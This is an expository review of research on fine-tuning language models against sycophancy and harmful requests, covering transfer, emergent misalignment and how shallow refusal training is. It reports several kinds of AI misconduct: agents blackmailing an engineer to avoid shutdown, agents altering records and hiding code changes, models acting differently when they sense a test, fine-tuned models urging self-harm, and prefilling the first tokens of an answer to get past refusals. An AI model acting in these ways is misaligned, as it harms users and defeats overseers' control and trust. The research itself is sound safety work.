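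Training a model on its own fresh answers has two advantages. If a developer changes the rules for how the model should respond, new answers will already follow them, while old ones would have to be rewritten. Old answers can also lower a model's abilities. Training Gemini to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. Lin and colleagues also found that a model's own answers were a better source for factual training.

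However, the age of the answers may matter less than the gap between the two models. In the jailbreak experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on refusals from its immediate predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was less resistant to jailbreaks than when trained on its own refusals, but it answered more harmless requests, so neither source was clearly better.

Irpan and colleagues also trained the model's activations instead of its answers, much as CASAL does for abstention. The loss compares the activations h for the prompt with the opinion to the starting model's activations h₀ for the plain prompt:

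loss = average of ‖ h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(plain prompt) ‖²

The average covers all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share, which here are the tokens of the question. To test whether this could work, they first copied the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the altered prompt. Resistance rose from 49% to 86%, almost exactly the ceiling estimated above. Training the model to produce those activations itself raised resistance only to 64%. Across the five models, training on activations reduced sycophancy about as well as training on answers, but it is harder to set up.

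### A cheap success and a costly near-failure

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) report the most striking result from little training in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions on general knowledge, science and common myths, each with a statement in which a user asserts the wrong answer. They then applied a version of the 2023 synthetic-data method to SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. The 1,600 training examples consisted of 800 questions, each with and without the user's statement, and the target was always the correct answer.

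On 100 held-out questions, the share of answers that changed when the user's statement was added fell from 24% to 1% after training. Accuracy with the statement present rose from 77% to 99%, and accuracy without it stayed at about 97%. Under a differently worded system prompt, the share of changed answers fell from 27% to 2%. Training took about 155 seconds, or roughly nine cents of GPU time at $2 an hour if it ran on one GPU. This was a single run, and with one changed answer in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, but the improvement is still far larger than chance could explain.

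The synthetic data was only a baseline in that study. Its main subject was a reward that needs no correct answers, based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys. The model answers each question 64 times, and each time also predicts what percentage of people would say "true". An answer earns

log( share of the 64 that gave this answer / share that the predictions implied )

plus a second term for an accurate prediction. Suppose that 40 of the 64 answers are "true" and the predictions implied half. "True" then earns log(0.625 / 0.5) = 0.22, and "false" earns log(0.375 / 0.5) = −0.29. The rule pays for answers that are more common than predicted. If the predictions already account for the model's habit of following the user, following the user earns nothing extra.

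Reinforcement learning with this reward cut SmolLM3's rate of changed answers from 23% to 4%, but needed about 80 times as much compute as the synthetic-data method. It was also less dependable, making no clear difference to the rate in three of four other small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The fourth, Phi-3, eventually gave the same answer to everything, which gave it a sycophancy score of 0% but an accuracy of 49%, so the researchers had to pick an earlier version by hand. The synthetic-data method was tested only on SmolLM3, so its results may vary between models too.

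Petrov and colleagues put far more work into false theorems. Their benchmark has 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model altered each problem to make it false but plausible, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the result. GPT-5, the best model tested that year, tried to prove 29% of the false statements.

To train against this, the researchers gathered about 15,000 other problems and altered half of them to make them false. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote over 30,000 answers. A judge model kept those that disproved the false statement and recovered the true one, along with genuine attempts at the unaltered problems. From the 13,000 examples left, the researchers drew a training set of 90% false theorems and 10% valid problems. Each run took 6 to 12 hours on four GPUs, which would cost about $50 to $100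 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Qwen3-4B accepted 55.6% of the false theorems before training and 51.0% afterwards, a difference of 23 problems out of 504. Given the sampling error, the true improvement could be anywhere from nothing to about ten points. The researchers also trained eight models with different mixtures and saw negligible gains whenever false theorems made up less than 80% of the data. Having the original model check and revise its own proofs lowered acceptance to 43.1% without any training.

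The two studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | True/false questions | False theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion parameters |
| Correct on unaltered questions before training | 97% | 33% |
| What the user does | Asserts a wrong answer | Asks for a proof of a false statement |
| What the model has to produce | One word after brief reasoning | A disproof or a corrected theorem |
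| Test questions | From the same set as the training questions | From different competitions, with expert checks |
| Sycophancy before and after | 24% to 1% | 55.6% to 51.0% |

The most obvious explanation is that Qwen3-4B's task was harder. SmolLM3 could already answer nearly all of its questions, so training only had to stop it from abandoning correct answers. Qwen3-4B could solve only a third of the original problems, and training a model to ignore the user won't help it find a flaw that is too hard for it to detect. Consistency training would have the same problem, because the model would have no good answer to the plain prompt to copy.

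The BrokenMath results partly support this explanation. On the proof problems, Qwen3-4B accepted 67% of false theorems when it had failed to solve the original, compared with 44% when it had succeeded. The gap for GPT-5 was similar, 48% against 22%. But lack of ability doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B accepted false versions of theorems it could prove, and the fine-tuning did little to correct that either.

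The comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of the other differences in the table. For instance, SmolLM3's test questions came from the same set of 1,000 as its training questions, which makes success easier. The percentages also measure different things, changed answers in one case and attempted proofs in the other. A fairer experiment would train one model on easy and hard false premises in the same format, or rewrite SmolLM3's true/false questions as requests like "Explain why the Danube runs through Madrid".

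### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, reasoning that people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them. Two studies from 2026 looked for the source in open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Yang and colleagues tested three model families for sycophancy involving pushback, opinions and flattery. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. To find out which training data might be responsible, they identified a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference training examples activated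 it to a similar degree, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. These measurements are suggestive but don't establish a cause.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO made OLMo 3 7B much more sycophantic. They asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet the 260,000 preference pairs used for DPO contain no example of a model giving in. A user corrects a fact in only 11 of them, and both answers in those pairs comply with a reasonable request.

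The explanation lies in which models wrote the answers. For nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every better answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every worse one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. DPO rewards whatever makes the better answers more probable under one writer than under the other, and this evidently includes habits that no single answer displays. The researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers and related each model's sycophancy to

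log( sycophancy rate of the better answers' writer / sycophancy rate of the worse answers' writer )

This ratio accounted for 76% of the variation. The model trained on the original Qwen pairs gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the same answers from the small model counted as better, it gave in 0.6% of the time. SFT on the better answers alone caused less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast two kinds of answer caused at least as large an increase as DPO.

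Both studies tested OLMo 3 7B, so their results can be put side by side:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Short objections (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |
| Increasingly elaborate objections (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Flattery (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

DPO raised sycophancy on every test. Both studies also found that the published version of another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to give in after its DPO stage, which used answers from a mixed pool of models. The studies' results differ mainly in size. Elaborate objections made the SFT model give in much more often, probably because they come with arguments and citations. It is less clear why DPO added 20 points on one test and 3 on the other.

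Neither result is much reason to blame human raters for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human judgements and found only a weak preference for agreeable answers. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, for example because the user was right. People may still have had an indirect influence, because much of the SFT data for open models comes from commercial models that had preference training.

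The two accounts have different consequences for a developer who wants a cheap fix at the end of training. If sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training, cleaning up the preference data won't remove it. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the data for pretraining and SFT, which is expensive. A late fix can still help, though. Consistency training and training on the synthetic true/false data both started from finished models, and neither required knowing where the behaviour had come from.

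If preference pairs can pass on sycophancy, the more immediate danger is that a late fix for another problem makes a model more sycophantic. This could happen when a team trains refusal on pairs written by a large and a small model, even if none of the answers are sycophantic. Reading the pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, and Blank and colleagues found that removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious ones had little effect. Measuring how sycophantic the two models are would be more informative, as would testing the trained model for sycophancy before and after the run. Swapping the labels wouldn't work in general, because the trained model would then learn to prefer the answers of a much weaker model.

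Some of the pressure to agree arises only when the model is in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A fix tested only on questions without a profile may therefore look more effective than it is.

### Users who are right

Training against sycophancy can overshoot and produce a model that rejects correct users. The experiments with the best results can't rule this out, because the users in them are always wrong. In Mytsyk and colleagues' data, every user statement contradicts the correct answer, in both training and testing. A model that had only learned to contradict the user would get a perfect score. It would also do well on the questions without a user statement, because they give it nothing to contradict.

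Consistency training has the same gap. The user in the training prompts always prefers a wrong option, so a model could learn to rule out whichever option the user prefers. It would then score well on the test, and its accuracy on plain questions wouldn't reveal the problem. The 2023 design avoids this by making users right as often as they are wrong. Adding correct opinions to the newer datasets would take almost no extra work, because a program already writes the statements.

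Consistency training would also have difficulty with correct opinions. If the model gets a plain question wrong and the user then suggests the right answer, the method trains the model to repeat its mistake. The method treats every opinion as irrelevant, but a pharmacist's view on a drug interaction is evidence, and a good assistant should sometimes change its answer in response. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

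BrokenMath comes closest to measuring overcorrection. A model that overcorrected would reject true theorems and solve fewer of the original problems. Qwen3-4B's success rate on those problems instead rose from 33.4% to 37.9% after training. That is reassuring, but the training barely changed how the model handled false theorems, so one would expect little overcorrection anyway.

The tools for a better test already exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call strongly challenging a valid claim "inappropriate pushback", though their headline rate doesn't count it. SycEval, the pushback test that Yang and colleagues used, distinguishes changes from right to wrong from changes from wrong to right. A model that never changes its answer scores perfectly if testers report only the changes from right to wrong, but they could detect the problem by also reporting the changes from wrong to right, which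 would be zero too.

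## Whether the gains carry over to new situations and other behaviours

Once in use, a model meets requests unlike anything in its training data. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the test was from the training examples. For a model trained to refuse questions like "How do I break into a house?", the distances run roughly as follows:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
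| The item | A question about breaking into a garage |
| The topic | A question about laundering money |
| The wording or format | The burglary question, set as a scene in a novel |
| The language | The burglary question in Hindi |
| The setting | A long conversation, or a task in which the model controls software |
| The behaviour | A user who is wrong about a fact |

The usual tests cover the first three. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues held back some of Egida's topics and disguises for testing, Yang and colleagues trained with CASAL on one trivia collection and tested on another, and Petrov and colleagues took BrokenMath's test problems from different competitions than its training problems. In most of these tests, the model gets one question, sometimes followed by a few objections, so the results can't show whether a behaviour lasts through a long conversation. Researchers often check one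 other behaviour, over-refusal, but few check whether refusal training changes sycophancy or whether training against sycophancy changes refusal.

### New topics

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras designed a study to measure transfer directly, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on one domain and tested them on another. The models went from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime requests to requests about violence. The study compared SFT with DPO and four other preference methods, using this measure:

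gap = score in the training domain − score in the new domain

In summarisation, DPO and similar methods that learn from a fixed set of answers had the largest gaps, and the researchers concluded that these methods specialise too much. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B suggest a different reading. They give the percentage of cases in which a judge model preferred the model's summary to a human one:

| Training on Reddit posts | Reddit | News | Gap |
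|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has a small gap between its Reddit and news scores because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit posts and about as well on news. Most of DPO's gap existed before training. DPO raised the score by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of the gain carried over. The gap can therefore measure transfer only if the starting scores are taken into account.

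The refusal training seems to have taught very little refusal, so there was little to carry over from one type of request to another. Before training, Llama gave safe answers to 38% of the cybercrime requests and 33% of those about violence. SFT on cybercrime examples brought the two models to about 39–42% on violence, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusal did not transfer. But SFT on violence examples got Llama to only about 41% on violence. The dataset's labels show which of two answers is safer, and the safer one may still be harmful.

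Refusal did transfer when the training answers were better. The researchers had a larger model write new answers to the violence prompts and trained Llama on those. With every method except one, Llama then gave safe answers to over 95% of violence requests and over 99% of cybercrime requests, although this training contained no cybercrime. KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, produced a good deal of transfer without the new answers. Training OLMo with KTO on cybercrime alone raised its share of safe answers about violence from 48% to 76%.

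The choice of training method can still undo such gains. SFT on the new answers raised OLMo's safety score on violence requests to 96%, but a subsequent round of DPO lowered it to 63%. The score does not measure over-refusal.

A judge can miss it when gains don't carry over to a new subject. Models trained on engineering questions seemed to do as well on cooking questions, but they sometimes answered like engineers. When one was asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, it explained how the vegetables absorb fat and prevent fires. These models' scores fell by three to four points when the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style.

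When the gains don't carry over well to a new domain, training on a few examples from that domain may be enough. In summarisation, training on a tenth of the newly written answers worked about as well as training on all of them.

### New kinds of error

Training can also improve results on a developer's own test set while worsening them on someone else's. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, found this for hallucination detection, which means spotting false statements in existing text. A model that gets better at this doesn't necessarily state fewer falsehoods itself.

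The researchers built a collection of about 42,000 pairs, each with a correct version and an altered one. Some are passages of Chinese or English text altered by a language model, which might change the operating system of Samsung's televisions from Tizen to webOS. Others are records of AI agents, with errors in the agent's plan, its use of a tool or its reading of the result. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with LoRA, using 5,000 examples each of Chinese text, English text and English agent records.

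The models improved at detecting, locating and correcting errors on new items from the same collection. On test sets from other researchers, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the outside test sets contain different types of error in more complex contexts. That explanation is more likely than a failure to transfer from Chinese to English, since the training data included English text and agent records. A model can learn to recognise the traces that one method of inserting errors leaves behind, and errors that arise in other ways lack those traces. Measuring transfer between languages would need a separate experiment, with training in one language and testing in another.

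### From conversation to tool use

An agent can send emails, edit files or run programs as well as answer questions. Anthropic found that safety training on conversations didn't fully prepare its models to act safely as agents. In one fictional test, an agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

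The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. They generated thousands in which an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only the transcripts in which it declined to. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

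| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an agent doing the right thing had surprisingly little effect, but adding an explanation of why it was right had a much larger one. The advice dataset matched the best result with 1/28 of the data, even though it contained no agents or tools.

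The datasets differed more clearly on tests that none of them resembled. The model trained on advice did best overall on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios had lowered the scores on those scenarios without a matching improvement elsewhere. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on test-like scenarios is therefore risky, because the test no longer detects the problem.

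The reasons themselves may not have caused the improvement. Claude drafted each answer in the advice dataset, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the recommended action or both.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. A simpler change, adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, made the models improve faster on the agent tests even though no task required a tool.

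All of this evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, and the behaviours tested are very different from the wrong answers and false theorems used to measure sycophancy. Good results on the blackmail tests also don't rule out other failures. In a follow-up, Anthropic published simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

### When bad behaviour spreads

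Fine-tuning can also change behaviours that have nothing to do with the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

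The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

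Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers in the dataset were wrong, but for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

Most studies measure the effect with a few dozen questions at most, and sometimes only eight. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, two of which are hallucination and sycophancy. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Their measure is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that training used up:

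shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model hallucinated on 20% of the items before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the results for five of the models were:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
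| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two newest models were affected least, but this doesn't prove newer models are immune. LoRA may have had little influence on Qwen3.8-27B because it left an important part of the network unchanged in 48 of the 64 layers, and Gemma-4-31B still had a large shift in deception (0.43). Ministral-3-14B was affected most, but it also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its new false answers may reflect lost knowledge. The researchers trained each combination only once.

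Datasets that trained models to be sycophantic or to hallucinate caused average shifts of about 0.3, more than twice the shift from bad financial advice. On the eight questions of the original test, though, models trained on these datasets scored no worse than those trained on the financial advice. A developer who used only those questions could therefore miss most of the damage from a faulty sycophancy or hallucination dataset.

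A change in sycophancy could also alter a model's scores on tests of other behaviours, if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that they became more sensitive to signs of being tested, such as a technical writing style.

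### Why the broad change is easier

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or bad advice in general. Both would fit the training data, which contains no good answers to questions from other fields. The narrow version also requires the model to distinguish medical questions from all others, which nothing in training rewards. Soligo and colleagues have argued that the broad change is easier to induce.

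Wang and colleagues found some support for this using reinforcement learning. They rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, and the models also became broadly misaligned. A reward carries very little information, so they take this result as a sign that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

Easier does not mean equally strong everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect weakens with distance from the training data. They took 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and ran them through each model before the harmful training, recording the activations in a middle layer. For each prompt, they then calculated

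distance = 1 − cosine similarity to the average training prompt

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, the prompts closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best result. The general pattern still held across many layers.

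Format is part of this distance. Rewriting harmful advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, kept the harmful content the same, but the code versions caused much less misalignment. The test questions look like requests for advice, which may be why bad advice usually has a stronger effect than insecure code.

### Reversing it with good examples

A small amount of good data can reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained the same model on secure code. After 120 secure examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training it on 120 correct health answers instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

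The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Training on good examples from another field apparently suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not returned to their starting level after 180 training steps.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether such reversals are as quick as they look. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers, and the model resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned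 again.

This evidence comes from one model and mostly one kind of advice, so it doesn't show that length explains the GPT-4o result. It does make the figure of 120 examples less certain, and anyone who repeats the experiment should match the answers for length.

### Does good behaviour spread too?

Training a model on ordinary good answers in one area doesn't seem to improve its behaviour in others. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was close to zero. There was room for improvement, particularly in deception, where the original models failed on 46% to 70% of the items.

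A likely reason is that the models already gave good answers to most of these prompts. Training a model on answers it would probably have given anyway changes its weights very little, whereas training it to give bad advice requires a large change. Reversing emergent misalignment falls in between, because the good examples only have to restore the model's earlier behaviour.

The advice dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* is the best evidence that training good behaviour in one setting can improve behaviour in others. Training on it improved a model's conduct as an agent, which the dataset didn't cover, and made misconduct in general less common. Unlike ordinary good answers, its examples dealt with situations that the model handled badly and explained the choice. Nobody has shown that training on a few hundred refusals or corrected facts can have the same effect.

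### Keeping a change narrow

Sometimes a developer wants a change that doesn't carry over. This is difficult even with harmless data. For example, teaching a model new facts can make it guess more. To the model, a true statement it has never seen resembles an invented one, so training it to make such statements can also encourage it to invent things. The biographies that Lin and colleagues had a model write from documents probably had this effect.

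Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found a comparable side effect for sycophancy. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer that was always correct and asked the model to confirm it, so the data contained no sycophancy. The model got better at mathematics but began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. It did this most often in mathematics and less often with capital cities and medical questions. The result makes overcorrection more plausible for sycophancy datasets in which the user is always wrong.

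They also tested how to prevent such effects, using harmful medical advice as a deliberately hard case. They wanted Qwen3-8B to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise. They compared seven methods, with about 300 examples of good behaviour available. Mixing these examples into the training data did not stop the bad behaviour from spreading beyond medicine. Giving them enough weight to stop it made the model worse at the intended task.

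A penalty on change gave the best results:

loss = SFT loss on the medical answers + λ × KL divergence on the good examples

The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero if they haven't changed. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Mixing only trains the model to keep one particular answer likely, which it can do by memorising 300 answers. The penalty also covers the alternatives to each token, so it constrains the model more tightly. This probably explains why it worked better than mixing, though it still left a trade-off between the two aims.

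Good examples mainly protected closely related areas. In the sycophancy experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic, while corrections about capital cities did not. The results varied widely between runs, but they fit the finding by Li and colleagues that the effects of training fade with distance.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model learns to produce it only when asked. Suppose a dataset of useful French answers is written entirely in capitals. Every training prompt would then ask for capitals, in the hope that the model writes normal French when a user doesn't ask for them. *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, describes two weaknesses. Prompts that merely resemble the request can trigger the capitals, and the model may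 also speak less French when the prompt doesn't ask for capitals, because every French answer in its training followed that request.

Their solution needs some clean examples (here, French answers in normal type) and pairs them with varied prompts that don't ask for capitals. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run. Across five such combinations of traits, the unwanted trait appeared under other prompts about as rarely as in models trained only on clean data. In the two combinations that involved harmful advice, emergent misalignment was also lower than with ordinary inoculation.

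The examples don't have to be sorted perfectly. Treating a clean example as contaminated did little harm, but treating a contaminated one as clean brought the unwanted behaviour back, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend counting every doubtful example as contaminated. Even with this method, the exact training prompt still triggers the unwanted behaviour.

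## Where in the model the change sits

A change that needs only a few hundred examples and a few dollars of computing may be shallow. The argument is that so little data can only make a model favour a behaviour it already has, and that a preference so easy to train in should be just as easy to remove.

Good experimental evidence supports the idea that safety training mostly selects behaviour the model already has. This doesn't settle whether the behaviour is easy to lose, which depends partly on where the change sits. Researchers have looked for the change in the words of the answer, in the model's internal activity and in its layers.

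### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 selected prompts and answers, without any preference training. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent. Thirteen examples were evidently enough to make the model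 refuse some harmful requests, but not to make it do so reliably.

Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond the first thousand examples, and that nobody had defined "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure it by retraining only a model's output layer, and found that this wasn't enough for reasoning tasks. But something can be present in a model without being readable from its last layer.

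*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a more general definition:

complexity = length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, using the model's weights

The program can contain compressed training examples, an adapter or just a prompt. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on school mathematics problems to 72%. Without such a program, the base models in the study scored between 3% and 30%.

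A little information can bring out much of what a base model can do, but the last few points on a test can take far more. The three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 base model reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, though this may be partly because that post-training had included practice problems for the same test.

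### What a base model can already do

Those measurements covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. To refuse, a model has to recognise a harmful request and produce a suitable reply. Base models can largely do both before any safety training.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognize harmful prompts. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts using only a model's activations. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three base models without safety training scored between 0.907 and 0.944. Safety-trained models that developers had built from them scored between 0.946 and 0.976.

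Safety training therefore only sharpened a distinction that was already there. But a classifier given only the words in each prompt scored about 0.84, so much of the difference is in the vocabulary, and the scores don't show that a base model has a sophisticated concept of harm.

The evidence on producing refusals comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave base models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of them, but to only 2% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85% to 1%. The models had learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to give the instructions.

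Safety training then only has to connect recognition with the opening of a refusal. That is little to learn, which helps explain why a few hundred examples can be enough. The connection isn't necessarily easy to break, though, because training could make it in one fragile place or in many. The number of bytes needed to describe a change therefore doesn't determine how many training steps would reverse it.

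### By position: the first few words

Qi and colleagues measured how much safety training had changed a model at each point in an answer. They fed harmful answers to the 330 requests into a chat model and its base model. At every position k, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token w, using the KL divergence:

Dₖ = Σ_w π_chat(w | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log( π_chat(w | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / π_base(w | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

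Here is an invented example in which the only choice is between a word that refuses and a word that complies. At the first position, the chat model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is

0.98 × log(0.98 / 0.10) + 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.90) = 2.16

Thirty words into a harmful answer, the probabilities might be 0.06 and 0.05. The divergence is then about 0.001, so the chat model behaves almost exactly like the base model from that point on.

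The measured divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The models' refusals were also very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

This makes the safeguard depend heavily on how an answer starts. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the whole answer itself. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and when it was given the first 40, it did so 57% of the time.

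The training objective explains why this can happen. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

π(h | x) = π(first token | x) × π(the rest | x, first token)

If training makes the first factor tiny, the product is tiny whatever the second factor is. In the worked DPO example, small drops in probability at 500 tokens made the burglary tips 3,000 times less likely. Making the first token alone 3,000 times less likely would lower the loss by exactly as much.

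The training data doesn't correct this. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the beginning, because people don't naturally give half a set of burglary instructions and then decline. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and once it consistently opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

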